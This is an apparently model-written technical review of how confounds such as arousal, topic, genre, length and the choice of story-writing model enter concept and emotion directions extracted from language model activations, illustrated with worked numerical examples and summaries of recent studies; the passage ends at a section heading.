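# Stimulus Set Confounds When Extracting Concept Directions from Synthetic Text

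## How a concept direction is extracted and how a confound enters it

A concept direction, or concept vector, is a direction in a language model's activation space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as fear, pain or being tested. To extract it, they run two collections of text through the model, one that expresses the concept and one that does not, and compare the resulting activations. They then use the direction to detect the concept while a model runs, or to steer the model's output towards it. Language models now write much of the text used for extraction, because they can produce stories about fear, for example, in any quantity and to any specification.

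The two collections together with their labels form the stimulus set. A confound is a property other than the target concept that differs systematically between the two collections. For example, stories about fear may be longer than the comparison texts, use more violent verbs and take place at night more often. Averaging over the stories retains these differences along with the fear. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) list length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing among the common differences in *AutoLexSteer*, and warn that the extracted direction may encode such artifacts instead of the intended concept.

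### From texts to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google with 46 layers, an activation has 4,608 entries, which makes it a point in a space with 4,608 dimensions. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that the further a text's activation lies along the direction for fear, the more strongly the model represents fear in that text.

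The usual way to find such a direction is the difference in means. Researchers reduce each text to a single activation, either by averaging over its tokens or by taking the last token, and then compute

v = (average activation over the concept texts) − (average activation over the comparison texts).

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes three variants of this recipe. The first subtracts a single prompt from another, the second starts by training a classifier on each part of a layer, and the third takes the main axis of variation among many paired differences. The paper settles on the difference in means as simpler and well supported.

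A direction v has two main uses, probing and steering. A probe scores a new text by projecting the text's activation onto v, after v is scaled to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of v to the model's activations while it generates text, to see how the output changes. If v contains a confound, the probe gives false positives on texts that share only the confound, and the steered model produces the confound along with the concept.

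To see how the confound gets in, write the activation of a text x as a sum:

a(x) = b + s₁(x)f₁ + s₂(x)f₂ + … + e(x)

Here b is an offset common to all texts, each f is the direction of one feature (the concept, arousal, topic, length, genre), each s(x) is the amount of that feature in the text, and e(x) is the remainder. Arousal is the intense or activated quality of an emotional state, whether pleasant or not. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) used a shorter version in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, with one target behaviour, the common offset and a noise term for everything the target texts do not share. They assumed that this noise is centred on zero, so it vanishes when averaged over many texts. A confound breaks that assumption because the target texts share it.

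Now subtract the two averages. The offset b disappears, since it is the same in both, and e(x) averages out. What remains is

v ≈ Δ₁f₁ + Δ₂f₂ + …

where each Δ is the average amount of a feature in the concept texts minus its average amount in the comparison texts. The direction is therefore the concept plus every other feature, weighted by its imbalance. Variation alone is harmless. If topics range widely but have the same averages on both sides, topic drops out. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point to this as an advantage over logistic regression, a standard classifier: when a second feature overlaps with the truth direction but varies independently of truth, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction and the difference in means does not.

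In an example with invented numbers, the features for the concept, arousal and a topic are perpendicular and have length 1. Concept texts contain on average 1.0 of the concept, 0.8 of arousal and 0.3 of the topic, while comparison texts contain 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The extracted direction is the difference, (1, 0.6, 0.2), which has length √1.40, or about 1.18. Its cosine is 1/1.18 = 0.85 with the pure concept and 0.6/1.18 = 0.51 with arousal, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

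Even with a cosine of 0.85, the direction can give a high score to a text that contains none of the concept. For instance, a car chase with arousal 1.5 above the level of the comparison texts scores 1.5 × 0.51 = 0.76, while a text with one full unit of the concept and nothing else unusual scores 0.85. A detection threshold halfway between the average scores of the two sets, at 0.59, would wrongly flag the car chase.

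Treating features as perpendicular is a simplification, and real ones may overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that without limits on vector length, two different features can have almost the same direction, and the direction that represents a feature can be nearly perpendicular to the best direction for reading it. Neither happens when the lengths are bounded near 1. If the concept and arousal overlap in the model, balancing the texts can't stop arousal from affecting the concept score. For example, if the model's own directions for the two have a cosine of 0.3, perfectly balanced texts recover the concept direction exactly, but the car chase still scores 0.45 on it.

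Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created the imbalance in real models' activations. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted its instructions into five topic groups, and built two stimulus sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. The direction from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 to that group's topic. If the topic and the concept are perpendicular, the direction's cosine to the concept can be at most 0.53. On a 0 to 2 scale that combines expression of the concept, fluency and instruction-following, the steering score fell from 0.565 with the natural set to 0.306 with the skewed one. When they removed the topic component from the skewed direction, the score rose to 0.583, so that direction had still contained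 the concept. Few researchers would overlook a 90% skew. The experiment establishes the mechanism but doesn't show how large the imbalances in ordinary stimulus sets are.

Confounds cruder than topic also arise by accident. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines directions built to improve logical reasoning by contrasting a model's successes with its failures. When the failures fall mostly in one answer class, the difference captures the preference for an answer label. Extracting the main axis of variation instead of the difference in means had the same result, so changing the estimator does not correct for an unbalanced set. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that the difference in means for a set of medical questions was a broad mixture of unrelated topics, although it was unusually coherent on one safety dataset. *Analysing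 the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024), an early survey of how well such vectors work, concluded that spurious biases contribute substantially to the measured effect for some concepts.

### More texts do not help

Generating more texts of the same kind is easy, but it does not remove confounds from a direction. In the sum above, the leftover term e(x) shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of texts, so a hundred times as many texts cut it to a tenth. The imbalances Δ do not shrink, so v gets closer to the concept plus its confounds as the stimulus set grows.

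In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how directions extracted from Llama 2 7B vary with the sample of examples and with the form of the prompt. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Directions from different random draws varied widely with 5 to 30 examples, but with 200 to 500, two draws gave directions with a cosine above 0.99. They then kept the questions and changed only the prompt form, by varying whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction came first, and whether worked examples preceded the question. Directions for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across these forms. Some of that difference comes from reading the activation at a different token, which the prompt form also determines, and the different directions steered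 the model about equally well on average. Even so, a cosine of 0.99 between directions from random halves of a stimulus set rules out noise but not a large confound, because both halves contain the confound.

### The choice of comparison texts

Since only imbalances enter the direction, the comparison texts matter as much as the concept texts. The way they are chosen varies a good deal. The documentation of *EasySteer* (2025), a steering package, allows the comparison set to be either the opposite of the concept or merely unrelated to it, and these can produce quite different directions. If the concept is panic, texts about its opposite, calm, differ in arousal by construction, while unrelated texts such as recipes differ in nearly everything.

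**Neutral text** is the simplest choice, but it cancels only what the neutral texts have in common with the concept texts. If the concept texts are stories and the neutral texts are dialogues between a person and an assistant, the full effect of narrative genre remains in the direction. This effect can be significant. Jorgensen and colleagues extracted directions for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories by this kind of averaging, and the words closest to the fantasy direction were "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

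Another option is to subtract **the mean of the other concepts**. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, extracted directions for eight emotions from labelled Reddit comments by subtracting the mean of the other seven emotions from each emotion's average. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeats on Gemma a study of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and subtracts the mean of all the emotions, including the target. The two formulas give vectors that differ only in length. With K concepts, the second vector is (K − 1)/K times the first. When there are no labelled counterparts, researchers subtract the average of the whole dataset instead, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) explains.

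This comparison removes whatever all the concepts share. If every emotion appears in a story, narrative genre cancels, and if every emotion appears under the same list of topics, topic cancels too. Any feature on which the target differs from the average emotion remains. Terror involves more arousal than the average emotion and boredom less, so their directions contain arousal with opposite signs. The result also depends on which emotions are included. Adding several kinds of anger to Khan and colleagues' eight emotions would shift the direction for fear, even though no text about fear had changed. Including too few concepts is also a problem. Xenos and colleagues found that a pool of five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit for their method, with a slight decline by fifty.

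**Matched pairs** address confounds by giving each concept text a partner with the same setting, characters, length and structure, but without the concept. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which the differences within pairs vary only along the target feature. Wang and colleagues build matched pairs for single words. To separate "bank" from "treasury", they give a model two lists of clues. Both contain "money" and "finance", but one adds "teller" and "account" while the other adds "bonds" and "reserve". They discard pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens and pairs that give the answer away. About 130 of 500 generated pairs pass all their filters.

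Pairing the texts does not by itself change v, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the two averages, however the texts are paired. Matching helps because it makes the two averages agree, but only on the properties the designer thought to match. For example, a fearful story and a calm story set in the same kitchen still differ in arousal.

To compare the options, we add story genre to the example as a fourth feature, with 1 for a story and 0 for a dialogue. We assume that stories about other emotions have an average arousal of 0.5 and cover the same topics as the concept stories. All values are again invented.

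| Comparison texts | Imbalance in arousal | Imbalance in genre | Imbalance in topic | Cosine to concept | Cosine to arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral dialogues | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Neutral stories | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Stories of other emotions | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Matched calm stories | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Matched stories of equal arousal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

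Matching on everything except arousal is barely better than using neutral stories here, because arousal was the larger confound. The neutral dialogues in the first row also make unrelated emotions look similar. When two emotions whose true directions are perpendicular are both compared with these dialogues, with the same imbalances, the extracted directions have a cosine of 0.58, all of which comes from the comparison set.

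Another way to reduce a confound is to combine datasets in which it correlates with the concept in opposite directions. Marks and Tegmark wanted a direction for truth, and found that in statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability the model assigns to the wording. In the negated statements, with "not" inserted, the correlation is −0.63. Pooling the two sets largely cancels the effect of probability while preserving truth. This method requires knowing the confound beforehand and having a way to reverse its correlation with the concept.

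### Denoising by neutral components

Much recent work on emotion directions adds a cleaning step after extraction. Researchers run a separate set of emotionally neutral texts through the model and apply principal component analysis to their activations, which finds the axes along which those texts differ most from one another. They keep the leading axes, usually as many as it takes to cover 50% of the variance, and delete from the concept direction whatever lies along them:

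v_clean = (I − UUᵀ)v

The columns of U are the retained axes, each of length 1, and I is the identity matrix. The formula subtracts UUᵀv, the part of v that lies along those axes. The idea is that topic, length and phrasing vary a lot in neutral text, so their directions should be among the leading axes, while the emotion direction should not.

The neutral texts differ between studies. Hollowell used 500 dialogues; van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used 40 stories; and *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a paper on simulating legal disputes, used 250. In *Reading Between The Lines*, the cleaned directions ranked the correct emotion 3.9th out of 23 on average for stories held back from extraction, compared with 12th by chance. The directions do distinguish the emotions, but the test cannot measure how much of this depends on confounds if the held-back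 stories have the same imbalances as the rest.

Denoising does not remove confounds that hardly vary among the neutral texts, because its principal components measure variation among those texts. Nearly all neutral texts are calm, so arousal hardly varies and its direction does not appear among the leading components. The formula therefore leaves the arousal component of v unchanged. In the example, if denoising removes topic completely, the direction changes from (1, 0.6, 0.2) to (1, 0.6, 0), and its cosine to arousal rises from 0.507 to 0.514. Similarly, a neutral set made up only of dialogues contains no variation between dialogue and story, so it gives the procedure no axis for that genre difference.

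In practice, arousal survives denoising. In Hollowell's cleaned vectors, the second main axis across the 171 emotions correlates at 0.67 with human ratings of arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues also find arousal after denoising, at a strength that depends on which model wrote the stories. These results don't prove contamination, because emotions differ in arousal and faithful directions should reflect that. But they show that denoising does not protect against arousal where it is unwanted.

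Cleaning can also remove too much. Neutral texts may vary in mild pleasantness, or in how much they talk about people, and a concept direction can legitimately overlap with such an axis. In the example, suppose the concept has a cosine of 0.5 to one deleted axis, while arousal is perpendicular to it. Deleting the axis removes a quarter of the concept component's squared length and leaves the arousal component unchanged. The cleaned direction then has a cosine of 0.71 to the concept, lower than before cleaning, and 0.57 to arousal, higher than before.

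Because of this risk, Khan and colleagues reported both raw and denoised results, and the results are mixed. Denoising improved the separation of emotions in the two small Qwen models they tested, as measured by AUC, the chance that a random text with the emotion scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The average AUC over all layers and emotions rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger. But when they used the eight emotion scores to classify tweets as positive or negative, denoising slightly lowered accuracy in both models, from 88.66% to 87.99% and from 90.70% to 90.09%.

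In the same paper, a single axis held more than 99% of the variance of the neutral texts at the selected layers. The 50% rule therefore deleted only that axis, as would any threshold between 30% and 70%. Deleting one axis cannot remove topic, length and phrasing separately from eight different vectors, which complicates the usual account of what the cleaning does. The large gain in AUC probably came from removing one very large source of variation that had swamped the scores, which is useful but falls short of removing confounds in general. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a similar limit for a related technique, applied to four emotion directions in a speech model. One shared axis accounted for over 60% of the four directions' combined squared length, and reducing it separated only one of three emotions that steering had merged.

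### When the property belongs to the concept

For some concepts, it is a mistake to treat arousal as a contaminant, as we have done so far. In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), William James asked readers to imagine rage without a flushed face, a heaving chest or an impulse to act. He could not do it himself. Without the bodily agitation, he wrote, the rage is "completely evaporated", leaving only a cool judgement that somebody deserves punishment. His argument rests on introspection, and he admitted that some people reported otherwise when they tried the exercise. He also limited it to emotions with a distinct bodily expression. The argument is hard to dismiss for rage, at least, and a text may no longer depict rage if its author removes all agitation.

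A confound is a property that happens to accompany the concept in one stimulus set, whereas a constituent is part of the concept itself. People can be enraged about parking or an inheritance, in two lines or twenty pages, so topic and length are confounds of rage, and a designer can balance them without losing part of the concept. Arousal is plausibly a constituent. Statistics on the activations can't determine whether a property is a confound or a constituent. *The regression trap*, a methodological paper on psychological measures, makes the parallel point that when two constructs in a regression overlap by definition, the variance they share belongs to both, and dividing it between them misrepresents at least one.

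How we judge a direction can depend entirely on whether we count arousal as a confound or as part of the concept. If arousal is a confound, the vector (1, 0.6, 0.2) has a cosine of 0.85 to the concept. If the concept consists of the first two features in the proportion 1 to 0.6, the same vector has a cosine of 0.99 to it, and only the topic component is an error.

The choice also affects how a designer should match the texts for arousal. Writing calm rage equalises arousal but risks replacing the concept with James's cool judgement. The designer can instead compare rage with equally intense terror or elation. This leaves the rage texts intact, and the subtraction removes what rage shares with other intense states. The resulting direction suits a researcher who wants to tell rage from terror. A researcher who wants to know whether a text expresses rage at all has reason to keep the arousal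 in and accept that a text about a car chase will score somewhat higher than it should.

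## Emotion vectors from generated stories, and what changes with the story writer

Several of the studies above follow a protocol that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in their 2026 study of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released neither the stories nor the code, so other researchers have rebuilt the procedure from its description. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, and Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, give detailed accounts. Hong repeated the work at full scale on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

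### The protocol

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories and was also the model under study. It wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The prompt specified a topic and a character who feels the emotion, and it ruled out the emotion's name and direct synonyms. The model had to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and surroundings.

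The researchers then ran the stories through the model and took its activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way up. They averaged the activations over each story's tokens from the 50th onwards, skipping the opening, where the emotion may not yet be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average activation for its stories minus the average for the other emotions' stories, denoised using neutral dialogues.

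Hong generated the full 205,200 stories in about 16 hours on two graphics cards, then compared the vectors with 12 short scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a daughter's first steps for happiness. The intended emotion ranked first in 9 of the 12. In an earlier run with 30 emotions, 10 topics and 5 stories per topic, it ranked first in only 6, though this comparison can't separate the benefit of more stories from the benefit of more topics. Steering did not carry over as well to Llama. Adding the vector for "blissful" to Claude raised its preference for a set of activities by 212 points on a chess-style rating, while adding the vector for "content" to Llama lowered Llama's preference by about 5.

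### What the design balances and what it leaves to the writer

Both sides of the comparison contain only stories, and every emotion uses the same 100 topics, so narrative genre cancels out. Topic also cancels out as long as the writer keeps to the premise. The ban on naming the emotion keeps its name from dominating its vector.

Nearly everything else depends on the writing model. The prompt sets no length and specifies a mix of first-person and third-person narration without assigning either to particular emotions. If the model tends to narrate grief in the first person and rage in the third, that difference becomes part of both vectors. Stories on the same topic can also describe different events. If the premise is a coworker who takes credit for a group project, the anger story may become a shouting match and the shame story a sleepless night, and the subtraction doesn't remove that difference.

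Arousal is especially sensitive to the writer's habits because the prompt asks for physical sensations without specifying how many or how intense. Following the same instructions, one model may give every frightened character a pounding heart, while another may have them stare quietly at a door.

Enforcing the ban on naming emotions can also unbalance the topics. Barenholtz uses stories from an independent replication in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote one story for each combination of 12 emotions and 100 topics. Only 709 of the 1,200 stories passed a check, and almost all of the others failed because they named an emotion. Between 41 and 91 stories remained per emotion, so the emotions no longer covered the same topics.

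### Two writers crossed with two readers

Van der Ben and colleagues tested the writer's influence directly. They used two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, whose training data is also public. Each model wrote 9 stories for each of the 171 emotions, or 1,539 stories per model. Each model then read both collections, giving four combinations of reader and writer.

For each combination and layer, they computed the 171 emotion vectors and their principal components. They correlated the first component with human ratings of the emotion words' valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and the second with ratings of arousal. Unlike the original protocol, theirs averaged over all tokens, and they don't mention subtracting the other emotions' mean. If they skipped this step, it should not affect these correlations, since principal component analysis normally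 subtracts the overall mean.

| Model reading the stories | Model that wrote them | Peak correlation with valence | Peak correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The original study reported 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal in Claude. Valence therefore replicates with either writer, but arousal approaches the original value only with Gemma's stories, and remains noticeably lower. In the paper's layer-by-layer values, two of the arousal peaks are slightly higher, at 0.21 for Apertus on its own stories and 0.43 for Gemma on its own, but the pattern is the same.

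If each model had read only its own stories, the gap between 0.17 and 0.41 could have meant either that Gemma represents arousal better or that it writes stories with clearer differences in arousal. The results from having each model also read the other's stories support the second explanation. The arousal correlation averages 0.31 for each model as reader, but it averages 0.43 on Gemma's stories and 0.19 on Apertus's.

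The crossing also tests whether a model does better on stories it wrote itself, perhaps because the phrasing is familiar. There is no sign of this, as the two matched combinations average 0.29 and the two mismatched ones 0.33. Apertus had its highest arousal correlation on Gemma's stories. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the difference lies in the texts, and suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in the bodily signs of arousal. They did not analyse the content of the stories, so this explanation is a guess.

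### How far the correlations can be trusted

Each peak is the highest correlation across 31 or 40 layers, so it is biased upwards. With 171 emotions, correlations between unrelated quantities have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.08. If 31 layers gave independent results, the largest correlation would typically reach about 0.18 by chance. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true chance level is lower, but 0.17 and 0.21 are still weak evidence for an arousal axis in the Apertus stories. The values of 0.41 and 0.45 are far too high to be explained by the choice of layer. From layer 7 onwards, Gemma's stories also have the higher arousal correlation at nearly every layer in both models.

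The size of the gap depends on the layer, however. At two-thirds of the depth, the point used in the original protocol, the arousal correlations are 0.09 and 0.22 in Apertus and 0.16 and 0.25 in Gemma, with the Apertus stories first in each pair. The gap there is roughly half as large as the gap between the peak correlations. In Gemma, the valence correlation peaks in the first half of the network, at 0.79 with Apertus's stories and 0.83 with its own, but is 0.02 and 0.10 at two-thirds of the depth. A researcher who measured only at the original layer would have concluded that valence does not replicate in Gemma.

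Gemma probably still represents valence halfway through its layers, since Van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of the 171 vectors stays similar across all layers. Valence is probably just no longer the largest source of variation, so the first component measures something else. The same could have happened to arousal in the Apertus stories. Arousal may lie along the third component or be spread over several, so its low correlation with the second component doesn't show that the vectors lack it.

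One possibility is that story length displaced arousal. Apertus's stories average about 215 words and range from 65 to 665, while Gemma's average about 144 and range from 81 to 298. With only nine stories per emotion, one or two very long ones can considerably shift an emotion's average length. If the activations depend on length, this variation could take up a leading component and move arousal to a later one, even if Apertus's stories differ in arousal as much as Gemma's do.

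With only nine stories per emotion, each emotion is also paired with at most nine of the 100 topics. The original design pairs every emotion with every topic, so the effect of topic cancels exactly, but here it doesn't. Agreement between the two reading models doesn't rule out this problem, because both read the same texts. If several calm premises happened to be paired with high-arousal emotions in one collection, for example, the effect would appear in both models. A second collection from each writer would have shown how much the correlation varies when the writer stays the same.

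Finally, a correlation across 171 emotions is weak evidence about any one of them. In either collection, the vector for fear could substantially reflect story length or night-time setting without noticeably changing these figures. A high arousal correlation could mean that the stories portray each emotion faithfully, but it could also mean that the writer exaggerates the bodily agitation in some of them.

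### Three writers and a fixed layer

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, avoid some of these problems. They studied Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, three models that process both text and images and have about 8 billion parameters each. The stories, 1,200 per emotion, were written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's large Qwen3-Max, and Qwen3-VL itself. They measured at a single layer, about two-thirds of the way up. The banned emotion names appeared much less often in their own two sets than in the Qwen2.5 stories. They found the emotion's name in 0.14% of the Qwen3-Max stories they inspected and 0.85% of the Qwen3-VL stories.

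The drawback was a smaller set of emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The table gives the correlations of the first two components with human ratings, averaged over the three reading models. The last two columns come from a second analysis, in which Xing and colleagues kept only stories whose emotion Qwen3-VL could identify.

| Story writer | Valence | Arousal | Arousal after filtering | Stories per emotion after filtering |
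|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 622 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 188 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 82 |

For any one writer, the three readers' arousal correlations differ by at most 0.07, whereas changing the writer moves their average by as much as 0.52. Qwen3-VL has no advantage on its own stories, where its arousal correlation is 0.78, against 0.81 and 0.79 for the other two readers. This agrees with the result from Apertus and Gemma, but is based on far more stories per emotion. The valence correlation now depends on the writer too, with Qwen3-Max well below the others, which qualifies one of the earlier findings.

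With only six emotions, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a shift in one emotion can change it a lot. The figures reliably describe these particular vectors, but they are a poor basis for ranking the writers.

Filtering raised the arousal correlation for two writers and lowered it for the third, and it narrowed the range across writers from 0.52 to 0.18. Part of the original difference may therefore come from stories in which the emotion is hard to recognise. But filtering also made the sets much smaller, and the filtered stories were not compared with random subsets of the same size. Xing and colleagues did make that comparison for one collection of photographs, where filtering clearly mattered in at least one model. Using a model to select stories also favours features the model associates with each emotion, which may include the confounds.

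The most informative figure for a single vector is the cosine between two versions of it from different writers, which averaged between 0.60 and 0.71 for the same emotion in the same model. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the versions have much in common. But at a cosine of 0.65, 58% of one vector's squared length is orthogonal to the other, and with 1,200 stories per emotion, little of that should be sampling noise.

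Suppose each version of the vector has a part common to both writers and a part specific to one, and the two specific parts are perpendicular to each other. If each version has a cosine c to the common part, the cosine between the versions is c². A value of 0.65 then gives c = 0.81, and averaging the two versions would raise the cosine to the common part to 0.89. This is a reason to use more than one writer, but it doesn't guarantee a clean vector, because the common part includes every habit the writers share. If both set their fearful stories at night, the averaged fear vector will still include a component for night.

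### From stories to faces

Pictures are a harsher test because a photograph of a face has no plot, narrator or word count. Xing and colleagues extracted vectors for the same six emotions from two collections of real faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB, and two sets of generated images, one of portraits and one of scenes. Within a model, text and image vectors for the same emotion had an average cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

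The relations among the emotions carried over from text to images better than the directions themselves. The researchers looked for a rotation that turns the text vectors of five emotions into the corresponding image vectors, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image sources, the rotated vector had an average cosine of 0.29 to 0.53 with the true image vector, and all 27 comparisons gave clearly better results than shuffled emotion labels. For the fourth source, RAF-DB, the average cosine was 0.08 to 0.21, and only four of nine comparisons passed the same test.

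Text vectors also changed how the models labeled emotions in face photographs, without any rotation. Adding a vector from face images to Qwen3-VL's activations while it processed a photograph raised the log-probability of the matching emotion word by 4.96 on average and lowered that of the other five by 1.43. Text vectors had similar effects in all three models, while random directions of the same length had almost none. Part of a story-derived vector must therefore represent something that stories and faces have in common, so these vectors can't consist only of story length, narration or plot.

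The experiment is less informative about arousal. Frightened faces look agitated, just as frightened characters act agitated, so arousal could carry over from text to images along with fear. Arousal can't be the whole explanation, since on average the vectors raised the matching emotion and lowered competing ones, several of which are also intense. But successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents only the emotion. A vector with a large irrelevant component may still steer well if that component doesn't affect how the model processes faces.

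Human-made material has the same problem. In all three models, the vectors from RAF-DB's photographs place disgust near happiness and fear near anger, whereas those from AffectNet place disgust near anger and fear near surprise. Xing and colleagues compared sets of vectors by computing the rank correlation between their distances for all pairs of emotions. The median correlation was 0.95 for different models with the same source, but 0.66 for different sources in the same model. Much of that difference comes from RAF-DB, which had a median correlation of 0.04 with the other sources, while those sources had a median of 0.75 with one another.

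### Vectors from text the model generates itself

Different stimuli are only one possible reason for two studies to disagree about an emotion. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared several others, using the same kind of rank correlation between lists of pairwise distances. In the main experiment, all the models processed the same fixed passages about 21 emotions. Correlations across five model families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, which Jeong interprets as a geometry of emotion that the models share. Some of that agreement probably comes from the passages, given how much the source mattered for Xing and colleagues.

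Jeong then compared these vectors with others extracted while the model generated emotional stories itself. The correlation was 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between reading about an emotion and expressing it may not be the only reason the vectors differ, because the extraction procedures also differed. For the passages, Jeong took activations from the last token, at the layer that best separated the emotions, and used the mean of all the emotions as the baseline. For the generated stories, Jeong took activations from the midpoint of the text, at the model's middle layer, and used neutral stories as the baseline.

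Extraction settings alone can produce disagreement of this size. Jeong changed eight settings of the generation procedure together, including the number of prompts and samples, the token position, the layer and the baseline. The vectors before and after the change had correlations of 0.02 in Mistral and 0.03 in Llama, but it is unclear which settings mattered. Noise may explain much of the disagreement, since one of the two configurations used a single prompt and a single sample. The other nominally had 50 samples per emotion, ten from each of five templates, but generation always used the most probable next token. That normally produces the same text each time a template is used, so the 50 samples may contain only five different stories.

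**Numerical precision** also affected the vectors. Storing the model's weights as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers saves memory but introduces small rounding errors. With all other settings fixed, vectors from the two versions had a correlation of 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. These differences are hard to attribute to arithmetic alone, because the model also wrote its own stimuli. A rounding error that changes one word early in a story can change everything after it, so the two sets of vectors probably came from different stories. Running both versions on the same texts would separate the two effects.

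Another comparison suggests that these correlations are unstable. In Mistral, the 16-bit vectors from passages and the 8-bit vectors from generated stories had a correlation of 0.41, higher than when only the procedure or only the precision changed. Jeong concludes that comparisons that change both mislead in different directions for different models. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because the generated vectors came from so few distinct texts. The result does not contradict the experiments on story writers, which changed the texts but kept the extraction settings and precision fixed within each reading model.

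### A later use of the recipe

Researchers have already begun to use story-derived vectors to measure emotion in other text. *Reading Between The Lines* applies them to depositions, the sworn questioning of witnesses before a trial. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 125 stories for each of 23 emotions, spread evenly over 25 topics, and Llama 3.1 8B processed them. The researchers then scored each turn of testimony on the 23 vectors in 55 real transcripts from American opioid litigation and 100 simulated ones generated by Claude Haiku 4.5.

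Real and simulated testimony separated largely along the first principal component of the scores, which explained 29.9% of the variance. For one witness, the real scores ranged from about 0.05 to 0.30 and the simulated ones from 0 to 0.08. The paper interprets the narrower range as the simulation failing to reproduce the emotional variation of real witnesses, although it calls the method exploratory and notes that it must be validated against human judgements.

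The difference could also come from the vectors. They were extracted from a single model's stories, and transcripts of human speech differ from model-written testimony in vocabulary, sentence structure and length as well as emotion. The scoring also averages each turn from the 50th token on, as the protocol does for stories. Witnesses often answer in a few words, and the paper gives no rule for turns that end before the 50th token. If the procedure drops them, the real scores cover only the longer answers. Rescoring the transcripts with vectors from a second writer's stories would be a simple first check on whether the gap depends on how Claude writes about emotion.

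## Stories that never name the emotion, tested with plain word vectors

The story prompt bans the emotion's name and its direct synonyms but allows other words that tend to accompany the emotion. Barenholtz measured how much of the result those words alone could reproduce by repeating the analysis without a language model.

### Replacing the activations with word vectors

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur near it in a large body of text. "Landlord" and "tenant" get similar vectors because they occur near similar words. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz used three public sets of embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, with 300 numbers per word, and represented each story by the average of its words' vectors. This average doesn't depend on word order.

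The subtraction, denoising and scoring are the same as with activations. Barenholtz held out 25 of the 100 topics for testing, the same 25 for every emotion, so a direction can't score well by encoding the plots of particular topics.

An invented passage illustrates what the ban leaves behind:

"Marek counted the coins a third time. The landlord wanted the rent by Friday, the pawnshop had turned down the ring, and his sister had stopped answering. He begged the clerk for one more week, his hands shaking, and offered her the watch off his wrist."

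The story contains neither "desperate" nor a synonym, but "begged", "pawnshop", "rent" and "shaking" are all words one would expect to find near "desperate" in ordinary text. A contented story with the same character and premise would use different vocabulary. Marek might pay the rent, whistle on the stairs and take his sister to lunch.

A handful of such words is enough to tell desperate stories from others much better than chance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that single words' projections onto the desperation direction have a standard deviation of 0.15, and that a 150-word desperate story contains eight words that each score 0.3 higher than the words in their place in other stories. The story's average rises by 8 × 0.3 / 150 = 0.016. If the words vary independently, the average of 150 of them has a standard deviation of 0.15/√150 = 0.012. The two groups of stories then differ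 by 1.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.82.

### What the words recover

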